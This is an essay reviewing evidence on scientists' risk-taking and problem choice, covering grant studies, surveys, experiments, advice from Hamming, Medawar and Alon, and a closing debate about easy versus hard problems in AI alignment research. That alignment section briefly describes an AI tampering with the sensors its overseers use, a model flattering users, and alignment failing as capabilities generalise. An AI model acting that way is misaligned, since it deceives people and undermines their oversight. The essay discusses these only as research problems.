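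Established scientists did not become more likely to publish highly novel papers after winning a grant. They may already have had secure jobs and other funding, so the grant changed little for them, or they may have kept the habits that had made them successful. Five years may also be too short to start a new line of work, get results and publish them.

### Longer and more forgiving funding

The best-known evidence that gentler funding conditions encourage risk-taking is a comparison by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) of biomedical researchers funded by the NIH with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder. In *Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH*, Azoulay (2015) describes most NIH grants as lasting three to five years, with annual reports that officials checked against the aims of the proposal. He writes that open-ended exploration under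 these rules was close to career suicide for faculty without tenure. Howard Hughes supports people for seven years, does not insist on early results and gives less weight to preliminary data. Leslie Vosshall, a mosquito researcher at Rockefeller University who later became the institute's chief scientific officer, has said that it funded her to do something "bold and new" without any preliminary data.

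Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso matched the Howard Hughes investigators with similar NIH grantees. The Howard Hughes investigators used more novel keywords and produced more hits, but also more flops. If the institute had simply picked better scientists, we would expect more hits and fewer flops, so the additional flops suggest that its investigators took more risks.

It does not show that the funding made them do so. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute may choose people who are already bolder, and Veugelers and colleagues note that Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso readily acknowledged that selection could explain the results. Even if the funding was responsible, it would be hard to separate the effect of its length from the effect of the funder's tolerance of slow starts, because the investigators got both. Surveys that ask researchers what they would do with longer grants avoid the selection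 problem, but the answers are about hypothetical funding.

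## Surveys and choice experiments with researchers

Grant and publication records show what researchers did, which depended on their deadlines and opportunities as well as their tastes. Surveys and choice experiments come closer to measuring taste itself, because everyone can be given the same options. However, most of the options are hypothetical, and people may not do what they say they would.

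### Doctoral students and their supervisors

Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström (2026), in *Risk in science*, studied whether life sciences doctoral students in Sweden share their supervisors' attitudes to risk. According to *PhD students' taste for risk mirrors their supervisors'*, Briefly's summary of a *Nature* news report, 1,223 students in medical science programmes at seven universities answered a survey. They rated, for example, how likely they were to join a safe project with a guaranteed paper in a mid-ranking journal, compared with a risky project less likely to succeed but more likely to lead to a paper in a high-ranking one. Shibayama and colleagues also used students' and supervisors' publications to estimate how risky their projects had been.

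Shibayama and colleagues found that students with bolder supervisors tended to be bolder themselves. Differences between supervisors accounted for about 25% of the variance in students' risk-taking. If the relationship is linear, the correlation is 0.5, so a student whose supervisor is bolder than 84% of supervisors would on average be bolder than about 69% of students. That is a strong link, but other factors account for the remaining three quarters of the variance, including funding conditions and previous work experience, which the study also found to matter.

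The link was stronger when supervisors mentored their students more often. Slashdot's *PhD Students' Taste For Risk Mirrors Their Supervisors'*, which quotes the same news report, adds that it was weaker when scientists outside the laboratory also mentored the student. We would expect both patterns if students learn their attitude to risk from the people they talk to. The link lasted ten years, even after students had left the place where they trained and changed research topic.

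Another possibility is that cautious students and cautious supervisors choose each other. Shibayama and colleagues got consistent results when they compared students who were similar in other measured ways, but this can't adjust for unmeasured traits. They also looked at students whose supervisor left partway through and was replaced. The longer the original supervisor had stayed, the more the student resembled that supervisor and the less they resembled the new one. If students had only picked someone like themselves, the time they spent together shouldn't matter. But a bad match might lead to an early change. A bold student who falls out with a cautious supervisor after a year and then finds a bold one would produce the same pattern, so changes due to retirement would be better evidence than changes the student asked for.

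Students and supervisors also usually share a method and a source of funding. If the method still has many easy extensions, both have a good reason to do safe work, even if neither influenced the other. This explanation is less likely for students who have since moved away and changed topic. However, the ten-year result presumably comes from publication records, since the surveyed students were still enrolled, and those records leave out failed projects and people who quit research.

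If supervisors pass on their attitudes to risk, as Azoulay and Greenblatt suspected of NIH-funded mentors, taste and career pressure are hard to separate even in principle, and easier funding would take a long time to change which problems students choose. Chiara Franzoni, who co-wrote *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, welcomed the Swedish study because debates about risk have focused on funding policy and neglected training.

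The students' answers are not a pure measure of their taste for risk either. A student who needs a paper to graduate may have to turn down the risky project even if they like taking risks. "Less likely to succeed" also doesn't specify the odds, so some students may have been avoiding unknown odds rather than known risks.

### What professors would do with a longer grant

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested whether longer funding makes researchers bolder. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American universities and analysed the answers of 4,175. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant to spend on any research project, and randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

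The grants were assigned at random, so bolder people were no more likely to get longer ones, as they may have been at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The question would be very hard to answer using real grants, because very few last more than six years and longer ones also tend to be larger.

The table shows how often professors chose each change, and converts the estimates into the effect of doubling the grant's length or size.

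| Change | Share of professors choosing it | Effect of doubling the length (percentage points) | Effect of doubling the amount (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

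Longer grants made professors less interested in speed, but on average had no clear effect on their willingness to take risks. Larger grants seemed to increase that willingness slightly, but Myers and Tham tested so many effects that this could be chance. Even for the clearest effects, changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% would change the share of professors choosing a given option by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

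Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. The effect of doubling a grant's length was about 7 percentage points larger for them than for those without tenure. Since 59% of the sample had tenure and the average effect was close to zero, doubling the length would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by very roughly 4 points.

The career-pressure account predicts this result. An assistant professor who faces a tenure decision in four years gains little from a grant that lasts eight. Myers and Tham suggest this explanation, but also note that tenured professors have more reputation and resources to risk. The experiment randomized the length of the imaginary grant but not who had tenure, so it can't tell these explanations apart. The result also fits the pattern in real publications, which became gradually more novel after tenure,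 without a sharp break. Job security seems to allow some bolder work but not to produce much of it.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute lengthened its grants from five years to seven because it believed that stable support lets researchers take more risk. By the same rough calculation, two extra years would lead fewer than 2 in 100 tenured professors to switch to riskier projects. The institute's programme may still have a larger effect, since it offers more than long grants.

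More than half of the professors said that the imaginary grant would let them pursue riskier projects, whatever its terms. A lack of money may have been holding them back, but Myers and Tham had no comparison group without a grant, and they let professors decide what "riskier" meant. Professors also had to choose exactly two changes, so someone who would expand ongoing projects, speed them up and take a little more risk could not report all three.

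In another part of the survey, the professors stated how large a longer grant would have to be for them to like it as much as a shorter one. On average they would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of a typical grant in the experiment, for an extra year. Myers and Tham expected less risk-averse researchers to care more about money relative to time, and found that they did. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants, hoping for bolder research, might therefore attract more cautious applicants. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of grants affect who applies more than they affect what the winners do.

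*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), which draws on the same survey, reports that professors who take more risks in their personal lives also describe their research as riskier. This could mean that a general taste for risk shapes what people study, in which case it matters who becomes a scientist. A simpler explanation is that some people exaggerate their boldness in both answers. Professors who spend more time raising money also seem to consider their research riskier. They may be counting the risk of losing funding as well as the risk of failed experiments, and a person could face a high risk of one and a low risk of the other.

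### When caution costs money

People may choose cautiously even when a bolder choice would be more rewarding. In *The Risk of Caution* (2020), Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues ran an experiment with 191 master's students in business and finance at the University of California, San Diego. The students were not scientists, but 37% had some research and development experience, and the programme trains people who may later decide which projects a company funds.

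Each student played the head of a company's research division. In each of a series of rounds, they saw seven reviewers' scores out of 5 for four imaginary projects, then ranked the projects. Carson and colleagues then drew the value of each project at random, from a distribution with the same average and variance as its scores. A project that divided the reviewers could therefore turn out much better or much worse than one they agreed on. The best quarter of players in each session won $25 and the best tenth won $100. Everyone else got only the $15 participation fee, so a player who came last earned the same as one who came in the middle.

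Prizes like these reward variance. Suppose a player needs to score at least 2 points more than they expect in order to win. If their total typically varies by 1 point (one standard deviation), their chance of winning is about 2%, but if it varies by 2 points, their chance is about 16%. A job candidate who falls below a committee's hiring threshold has the same reason to gamble.

Most players avoided variance, choosing the less variable of two options with the same average score 75% of the time. Overall, they picked high-variance projects 31% of the time and low-variance projects with the same average 36% of the time. The gap grew from 5 points to 9 when Carson and colleagues displayed the variance next to the scores, although this should have made it easier to see that high variance was the better choice. The quarter of players who chose the most variance were three times as likely to win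 a prize as the quarter who chose the least.

Carson and colleagues call this variance aversion. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain it, because the players had nothing to lose. The team found less variance aversion in players who said they would take risky gambles with money, and concluded that choosing the right people to run research may matter as much as paying them to take risks.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to scientists. Finance courses teach that variance is bad for a given average return, and players who had taken more of them avoided variance more. Players who had worked in research and development avoided it less. Some players may also have assumed that a project with divided reviews had something wrong with it. In an hour-long game, people may fall back on habits they would question if they had months to choose a project.

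### Choosing among other people's proposals

Biomedical researchers leaned slightly the other way in an experiment reported in *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023). The 313 participants had all won NIH grants. In each of four rounds, they ranked four proposals for funding. They could read the titles and abstracts of real projects and invented scores from a review panel.

The researchers cared most about the average score, but when averages were equal they tended to prefer proposals that reviewers disagreed on. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance. For example, two of the proposals had an average of 6.3 but variances of 3.3 and 9.5. Both would rank near the middle of the set by average alone, but under the researchers' preferences the higher-variance proposal would rank above 63% of the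 set and the other above only 44%.

The NIH mostly ranks proposals by their average scores. Carson and colleagues estimate that using these researchers' preferences instead would change about 5% of funding decisions, and about 10% if only people close to the subject decided.

Researchers who knew a proposal's field well had a stronger preference for proposals whose reviewers disagreed, while those further from the field hardly cared whether reviewers disagreed. This difference appeared among participants who said they always looked at the abstracts, but not among those who rarely or never did, so it seems to depend on understanding the work. The pattern resembles Heath and Tversky's finding that people prefer to bet on subjects they know. It also goes against the worry that experts will be especially hard on risky ideas in their own field, at least when they are weighing other reviewers'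 scores rather than writing their own reviews.

Tighter budgets reduced this tolerance. Another 250 researchers chose four proposals out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop a proposal with more divided scores than those they kept. When the budget grew instead, they did not use the extra money to add more divisive proposals. A funding cut might therefore make a field more cautious, and a later increase might not reverse that.

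Disagreement among reviewers is only a rough sign that a proposal is risky. They may disagree because it is bold, but also because it is badly explained or some of them misunderstood it. Carson and colleagues found that participants' personal risk aversion did not strongly predict how they felt about divided scores. Those who liked divisive proposals may have believed that good ideas often divide reviewers.

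Judging other people's projects also differs from choosing one's own because somebody else suffers the consequences of failure. Like Evans's venture capitalist, a funder can back several long shots and be content if one succeeds, but each may be somebody's only project. A professor who advises the doctoral student to try the open question would enjoy reading the answer, but won't lose their job if the student doesn't find one.

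The person judging a project also doesn't need the skills to carry it out. An expert may think a proposal is excellent but would never attempt it themselves, because it requires five years of work with a technique they don't know.

However, scientists' cautious ratings of AI-generated ideas suggest that having nothing to lose doesn't reliably make people bold. NIH grants with riskier results are also renewed less often, even though the review panels include researchers much like those in Carson and colleagues' experiment. This may be partly because panels average their scores, so a few doubters can cause a proposal to be rejected even if other reviewers love it. Reviewers may also be more cautious with real money than in an experiment.

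### What researchers say is holding them back

Researchers often describe much larger constraints when they talk about their own careers. Fast Grants, which was set up in 2020 to fund COVID-19 research quickly, surveyed scientists it had supported. Of those who answered, 78% said they would change their research programme substantially if their funding were unconstrained.

This conflicts less than it may seem with the small effects that Myers and Tham found, because they compared a single grant with a slightly longer or larger one, whereas the Fast Grants survey asked about removing restrictions altogether. A professor may ignore two extra years on one grant but choose very different work if nobody has to approve it. The 78% may not all want riskier problems, though. Some might buy better equipment, work more slowly or return to an old subject that funders consider unfashionable.

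The scientists in the survey were also an unusual group. They had applied to a programme that promised quick money with little paperwork, so people frustrated by ordinary funding may have been more likely to apply. They had a reason to want more funding of this kind, and saying that funders prevent bold work is more flattering than admitting to liking safe work.

Even a survey of the researchers under the most career pressure, such as one of about 350 UK geographers on insecure contracts, can record how insecurity feels to them but can't show what they would work on if they had permanent jobs. Those with the strongest complaints may also be the most likely to reply, and such surveys miss people whom insecurity has already driven out of research.

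Low response rates raise similar doubts about the larger surveys. About 3% of the professors Myers and Tham contacted completed their survey, and about 9% of the biomedical researchers contacted for the two experiments by Carson and colleagues completed those. To check for bias, Myers and Tham randomly assigned reminders and incentives, which raised the completion rate from 1.9% to 4.5%, and used the difference to estimate how reluctant respondents might differ from willing ones. They found little sign of bias. Their respondents' stated salaries also mostly matched public records, but people who report their salary honestly may still be bad at predicting what they would do with a grant.

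IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences* reports that people's answers to survey questions about risk correlate only weakly with their choices in experiments. The same researcher could look bold in a survey and cautious in an experiment, so a weak link between personal risk aversion and research choices may partly reflect bad measurement.

Researchers could separate taste from pressure more directly by asking the same students the Swedish question twice, once as things stand and once supposing they were guaranteed a permanent job. The difference between their answers would still be hypothetical, but it would show how much of their caution they expect a secure job to remove.

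## Advice from working scientists on important and soluble problems

Scientists who talk about their own careers can describe motives and worries that publication records leave out, such as keeping a project going out of pride or fearing for years that a rival would finish first. Their testimony is a poor guide to how common these experiences are, because each has seen only a few laboratories and remembers some colleagues better than others.

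Probably the best-known testimony about problem choice is a talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) explained why he thought so few scientists do significant work and so many able ones are forgotten. He became interested in the question at Los Alamos in the 1940s, where he ran computing machines for Hans Bethe and other physicists and, he admits, envied the physicists.

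### Questions at lunch

At Bell Labs, Hamming ate lunch with the mathematicians and then with the physicists, moving on when he was no longer learning much. He then joined a table of chemists and asked them, "What are the important problems of your field?" After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and they didn't expect it to lead to anything important. They no longer welcomed him after that, so he had to eat with somebody else.

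A few months later one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming he had spent the summer thinking about which problems in his field were important. He hadn't changed his research, but he thought the exercise had been worthwhile. McCall became head of his department within a couple of months, and later a member of the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard the other chemists mentioned in scientific circles, and concluded that they had been unable to ask themselves which problems were important.

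The story is weak evidence that the question helps. McCall was doing the same research as before, and he was promoted so quickly that the promotion was probably a reward for earlier work. He may have taken the question seriously because he was already the most ambitious person at the table.

Hamming considers a problem important only if someone has a "reasonable attack" on it. He says that time travel, teleportation and antigravity are not important problems for this reason. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. When he complains that most scientists avoid important problems, he means problems that they could attack.

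By this definition, a problem must be tractable to be important. If the chemists had replied that their field's biggest problem was hopeless, Hamming could have answered that it was therefore not important and asked them to name another. The doctoral student's open question is not yet important either, however much an answer would change the field, because nobody knows how to start on it. Hamming doesn't say how promising an attack has to be, so the student can't use his rule to decide whether a 5% chance of success is enough.

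Hamming advises keeping problems in mind even when there is no way to attack them yet. He says most great scientists have between 10 and 20 important problems that they are looking for a way to attack, and they drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He uses "important" more loosely here. Hamming himself spent Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, on large questions such as how computers would change science. A student could do the same while working on the extension, and it would take far less time than spending two years on the open question.

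He also recommends changing a modest problem into a better one. He once had to solve a set of equations for a military project on an early digital computer, and was using a crude method. He realised the job could show that a digital machine could beat analogue computers at their own work, so he developed an elegant method that other people used for years. Later he decided to solve isolated problems only as examples of a whole class. The doctoral student could do the same with the extension by asking what makes the supervisor's method work in general. If that proved too hard, the student would still have the single new case to publish.

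### Medawar's art of the soluble

The writer Arthur Koestler complained that scientists don't seem to tackle the big, hard questions. The immunologist Peter Medawar, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1960, replied that if politics is the art of the possible, research is the art of the soluble. A reader's review on LibraryThing's page for *The Art of the Soluble* describes the exchange. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes a passage in which Medawar writes that good scientists study "the most important problems they think they can solve". He adds that this is why researchers have not yet taken up some of the most important problems in biology.

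Medawar's advice is close to Hamming's in practice, but Medawar keeps importance and solubility separate. He can call a problem important and also think that nobody should work on it yet. That seems clearer, because a field needs a way to describe problems that matter enormously but that nobody can attack.

One of Medawar's reasons is that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond their competence. This reason depends on how scientists reward each other, and it fits Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which the community sees results but not effort. It would be much weaker if colleagues learned to admire a well-planned failure. His other reason, that scientists are paid to solve problems and not just to grapple with them, would still hold.

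Medawar thought scientists could make difficult problems soluble, rather than wait for them to become so, by devising means of getting at them. This is how he defines the art of research in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sir Peter B. Medawar*. The molecular biologist Max Perutz gives examples in *True Science*, his London Review of Books review of Medawar's *Advice to a Young Scientist*. Fred Sanger and Dorothy Hodgkin began studying the structure of insulin without a clear idea of how they would determine it. Sanger invented chemical methods for problems that other people thought were insoluble, and won two Nobel Prizes.

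Sanger might never have started on a problem if he had first needed a way to attack it. Hamming could reply that a talent for inventing methods counts as an attack, but then it is hard to tell in advance who has that talent.

### Alon's diagram with three problems

Alon applies the same idea by comparing problems on two axes, feasibility and interest, where interest means how much a project would add to verifiable knowledge. Alon first rules out any problem that another one beats on both axes. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, where a more interesting problem is always a harder one. The choice among them depends on how much weight a person gives to each axis.

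Suppose the doctoral student has a third option: repeating an old measurement more precisely. The times and interest scores in the table are invented. The last two columns subtract a penalty for each year of work from the interest score, which is one simple way to weigh interest against time.

| Problem | Expected time | Interest (out of 10) | Score if each year costs 0.5 points | Score if each year costs 2 points |
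|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the supervisor's method | 1 year | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Repeat the old measurement | 3 years | 2 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Answer the open question | 6 years | 9 | 6 | −3 |

The extension is both quicker and more interesting than the measurement, so the student can cross out the measurement without deciding how much a year is worth. The extension and the open question are both on the front. They score equally if the student subtracts 1.2 points for each year a problem takes. A student under pressure to finish would subtract more and choose the extension, while a professor with a permanent job might subtract less and choose the open question, even if they agreed on how long each problem would take and how interesting it was.

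A problem can also become more feasible. If a new instrument cut the time needed to answer the open question to two years, the student should choose it unless a year is worth more than 6 points. The great scientists Hamming describes wait for openings like this.

However, an expected time doesn't show how uncertain a project is. Suppose one problem will certainly take three years, while another is equally likely to take one year or five. Both have an expected time of three years, so they rank equally on the feasibility axis. A student with four years left is sure to finish the first but has only an even chance of finishing the second. With two years left, the student should choose the second, because the first can't be finished in time. A problem that may have no solution is even harder to place on the axis, because nobody can give it an expected time without deciding when to give up.

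Interest is subjective, and Alon thinks scientists confuse their own interests with those of people around them. He suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. This helps separate taste from career pressure, since nobody would be there to hire you or be impressed, although people may find it hard to set aside habits they learned from their field. Another good sign of real interest is a question that keeps coming back for months or years, as the open question does for the student.

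Alon does not let new students and postdocs in his laboratory commit to a problem for their first three months, which they spend reading, discussing and planning. That is about 6% of a four-year doctorate but a quarter of a one-year contract. Alon accepts that some people cannot choose their own problems or take this long, especially when funding is short and a grant deadline is near. He advises them to find support and try to get into a better situation.

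### When to take the risk

The advisers disagree about when in a career to attempt a difficult problem. Alon would give a new student an easy problem and save the grand challenge for the head of a new laboratory. Medawar partly agrees, stressing in a passage in Goodreads' *Advice To A Young Scientist Quotes* that getting results, even unoriginal ones, is psychologically important. But he also told scientists "of any age" that they must study important problems to make important discoveries. Someone could follow both pieces of advice by joining a senior scientist who works on an important problem and starting with a small part of it. Perutz reports that Medawar recommended such an apprenticeship.

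The physicist Steven Weinberg was more encouraging about early risks. In an essay in the *FGLS reading package*, a set of readings for doctoral students, he recalls hearing particle physics dismissed as a mess and deciding that this was a good reason to work on it. He advises students to "go for the messes" and to forgive themselves for wasting time, since until then their professors have given them only problems known to be solvable. But a messy field may still contain safe problems, perhaps even more than a tidy one, because fewer people have found the easy results.

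Wentworth (2022), in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, gives the advice most opposed to Alon's. He tells people starting AI alignment projects to identify the hardest parts of the problem and work on those directly. Otherwise, he warns, they will spend several years on ideas that don't advance the field. His advice assumes that newcomers can make some progress on the hard parts, which other alignment researchers dispute.

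Hamming says that beginners may not control what they work on, but that moderately successful scientists can choose their problems. He thinks great success then makes it hard to work on small ones. After Walter Brattain shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, he could work only on great problems, and Hamming believes that fame ruined Claude Shannon's career after information theory in the same way. Both stopped doing the small projects that large results grow from. A strong reputation can therefore push scientists towards problems that are too ambitious, which economic models of career pressure tend to overlook.

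To avoid this, Hamming recommends moving to a nearby area about every seven years and starting again as a beginner. The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured suggests that the first papers after such a move will do worse than usual. Someone with Hamming's job security could withstand that, but a postdoc probably couldn't.

Alon and Hamming disagree partly because they have different aims. Alon wants students to gain confidence and enjoy their work, whereas Hamming is explicitly talking about Nobel-level research. A student who mainly wants to stay in science should give more weight to Alon.

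### What happened to the people nobody asked

Advice from successful scientists suffers from survivorship bias, the error of learning only from those who succeeded. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 young scientists, 1,000 choose bold problems and 1,000 choose safe ones. Twenty of the bold group become famous, and 600 have to leave research. One of the safe group becomes famous, and 200 have to leave. Someone who interviews all 21 famous scientists will find that 20 were bold. Boldness made fame 20 times more likely in this example, but it also tripled the chance of having to leave research, which the interviewer can't learn by talking only to the famous scientists. Using the greater novelty of prizewinners' papers as evidence for taking risks has the same weakness.

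Hamming did better than most advisers because he compared great scientists with able colleagues who achieved less. He attributes the difference to drive, courage, a willingness to work with the system and a few other traits. But he already knew who had succeeded when he made these judgements, and he describes nobody who followed all his rules and still failed. He concedes that pursuing a new idea often doesn't work out. He says the struggle to do first-class work is worth it, but admits his sample is biased because he never dared to ask people who hadn't done any.

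Famous scientists' careers survived even the failures they describe. Medawar twice spent two years looking for evidence for hypotheses that turned out to be groundless, and remembered being miserable. A postdoc on a two-year contract would have been out of a job each time. Perutz took 22 years to solve the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. He writes that the physicist Lawrence Bragg lent his "great name" to secure support during the lean years, and that others are not always so fortunate. Without Bragg, the same choice of problem might have ended Perutz's career, and people would not have sought his advice.

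Perutz thought that young scientists needed more talent and determination than he had needed in the 1930s, because research methods had become sophisticated and crowds of people were already working on most important problems. He ends his review by telling the young to take no notice of their elders, and acknowledges that this is paradoxical advice from an elder.

After Hamming's talk, a listener observed that established scientists need not worry much about risk, but that young people seemed very concerned about it in such a competitive environment. Hamming replied that his own generation got its courage from winning the Second World War. He could not recreate that experience, and he did not blame younger people for lacking the same courage. He treated their caution as a lack of courage, although the listener had suggested that the job market caused it, and he offered them no advice.

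Hamming also told the audience that management can do very little, but one of his own stories suggests otherwise. He once met a colleague named Clogston, thought little of him, and would have fired him. Clogston's manager kept him on, and Clogston later invented a new type of cable and kept producing good ideas. This is only one case, but a patient manager can give a scientist time for a slow start, which a scientist who depends on the next grant often doesn't have.

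### Hamming's question as an exercise

Rationalists, a community interested in improving how people reason, have turned Hamming's question into an exercise. Many of them are concerned about AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, adapted the question to ask people what the most important problems in their lives are and what is stopping them from working on them (CFAR!Duncan, 2022, *Appendix*). Participants prepared by answering written prompts, such as what their main bottleneck is. Four or five people then met in a "Hamming Circle" and spent 20 to 30 minutes discussing each person's problem.

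Retellings have exaggerated the story. CFAR's 2016 handbook, which a commenter quotes under *The Hamming Question*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, claims that Hamming inspired some colleagues to make major changes in what they worked on. When another reader asked for examples, the reply was the story of the chemists' table. In that story, the one person who told Hamming that the exercise had been worthwhile had not changed his research.

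Commenters on *The Hamming Question* also give reasons why a sensible scientist might not work on the most important problem. If many talented people already work on it, another scientist may contribute more to a smaller, neglected problem. One commenter thinks most scientists have already asked themselves the question and would love to solve the biggest problem in their field if they had a good chance of doing so. Another objects to using the question outside science, because a neglected scientific problem can usually wait, while in most other work somebody has to keep doing the less important tasks.

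In *Research Hamming Questions*, Wentworth (2022) turns the question back towards research by asking readers to set a timer for at least two minutes and write down the most important problems in their field. They then do the same for related questions, such as what the field would have achieved if it were perfect, what it cannot yet measure, and which bad incentives or other social barriers hold it back. These questions could help people find a way to approach a problem as well as the problem itself. For example, a field that cannot measure something might make progress if somebody invented a way to measure it.

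Wentworth used the exercise in late 2022 in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022), a participant's account, describes six weeks of online workshops. In the last week, participants spent five minutes on each set of questions, and the next day they used their answers to plan projects. The account's writer found the questions very useful but could not make a good plan, because they did not know how to divide their time between building skills and doing research.

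## The dispute over easy problems in AI alignment

Wentworth tells new alignment researchers to start with the hardest parts of the problem because he thinks most of the field avoids them. Several of his critics agree that alignment researchers prefer tractable problems, but think this preference is often justified.

The alignment team at the AI company Anthropic tries to understand the risks of AI models and to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless, according to the company's *Alignment* page. Some alignment work deals with faults that researchers can measure in current models. If a model flatters its users, a researcher can count how often it does so, change its training and count again. This feedback loop may take only days.

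Other alignment questions concern systems far more capable than people. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worries about the point at which an AI's abilities rapidly become general. He expects its alignment to carry over less well than its abilities, so much of what researchers had established about its behaviour might stop being true. Experiments on today's models give only indirect evidence about whether this would happen, and researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

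### Why a field might drift towards easy problems

Wentworth's December 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment* opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. Wentworth believes that the large majority of people in AI safety are doing this, and offers two main explanations.

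He thinks the biggest cause is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two fictional computer science graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress, and carries on. Funders can see Bob's results but cannot easily measure whether they make anyone safer, so they keep paying him. If Alice had stayed with her problem, she might have burned out or lost her funding.

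After enough rounds of this, most people in the field resemble Bob, even if just as many started out like Alice. In O'Connor's simulated laboratories, selection often favoured risk-takers because a few large successes made up for many failures. Wentworth's story has no large successes, since nobody solves a hard alignment problem in a few months. Alice has nothing to show for her work in the story, though her knowledge of why the problem is hard might save the next person a lot of time, and in Lukyanov's model a record of it could also help her reputation.

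Wentworth thinks AI companies also select among ideas. He imagines the head of a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and needs a safety strategy. One expert's view implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while another's leaves a little room for racing. The company adopts a version of the second view and keeps racing. Its researchers could then work on the problems that matter under that view, even though nobody asked them to avoid the others.

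Wentworth's other explanation concerns how a newcomer thinks. Carol, also fictional, begins working on eliciting latent knowledge and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would detect a failure, so researchers could not learn by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she sees no way to begin and within seconds turns to something easier. Afterwards she might justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that an easier version will still be useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't consider whether her work helps with AI far more capable than people, and her friends treat it as useful anyway.

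These explanations assume that most of the field is looking in the wrong place. Wentworth says that arguing for this properly would take hundreds of pages, and he apologises for speculating about the motives of the researchers he criticises. He gives no figures for how many newcomers start on hard problems, switch or leave. He concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on.

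The post's closest thing to data is a remark about a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably did what Carol does, adding an assumption and then claiming the puzzle was impossible without it. Every level has a solution, so calling one impossible is clearly a mistake, but nobody knows whether the alignment problem has a solution of the kind Carol briefly imagined.

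Wentworth adds that if someone argues Carol out of one excuse, she will promptly find another. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because any reason a researcher gives for choosing an easy problem can count as an excuse. To show that researchers leave hard problems too soon, Wentworth would need evidence that does not depend on judging their reasons, such as how long they work on a hard problem before leaving it.

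### When the easier problem may be the right one

One commenter on Wentworth's post replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is an efficient way to choose problems by tractability, and that it does harm only if researchers ignore relevance. The commenter also doubts that anyone knows which hard problems are important. Theorists' lists of these problems differ. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, published his, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded with a long list of disagreements. Most of these theorists must be at least partly wrong, so a newcomer who commits to one expert's hard problem could spend years on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach.

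The commenter thinks this has happened about as often as streetlighting. They roughly estimated, inviting correction, that alignment researchers once spent around 30% of their time on decision theory (the study of rational choice). They also understood that MIRI's leaders around 2012 saw several problems that somebody had to solve, and focused on decision theory partly because it was the one they could best hire for. If that is right, some of the most abstract work in the field was chosen partly because it was tractable.

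Many "core hard problems" are also not yet questions that anyone can research. For example, people cannot tell from a very capable AI's output whether its consequences will be good. This is a serious difficulty, but it gives a researcher nothing specific to try. By contrast, a researcher can try to edit a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, and can tell whether the edit worked. The commenter argues that researchers can solve the hard problems only by turning them into well-defined ones like this. Medawar said much the same about making difficult problems soluble.

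The well-defined problem may lose its connection with the original one. The commenter accepts this and cites interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, where extremely able people often pursue work that leads nowhere. So the two sides agree that a researcher needs a problem that is both tractable and relevant. They disagree mainly about how often people check for relevance.

Two of Carol's excuses, making a simplifying assumption and trying an easier version first, are standard advice for solving problems. The commenter says that solving easier versions has a great record in complicated engineering, provided that somebody eventually solves the hard version. Aircraft designers, for instance, test a small model in a wind tunnel before building the full-sized plane, which works because they know how to convert the results to full size. Alignment researchers have no comparable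 rule for converting results from current AI systems to much more capable ones. The engineering record is a poor guide if Soares is right that alignment may break down just as capabilities become general, but a fairly good one if capabilities grow more smoothly and old methods keep working with some adjustment.

### Skill, incentives and quick feedback

Wentworth thinks newcomers turn away from hard problems mainly because they lack the technical ability to see how to approach them. He reports that physicists often see an approach immediately, and recommends recruiting people with roughly the skill of a physics postdoc and giving them a community mostly separate from the current field. He praises the crowd at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as an example of people who were not turning away. One of the conference's organisers had mixed feelings about the compliment and thought blanket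 dismissals of mainstream alignment research were silly.

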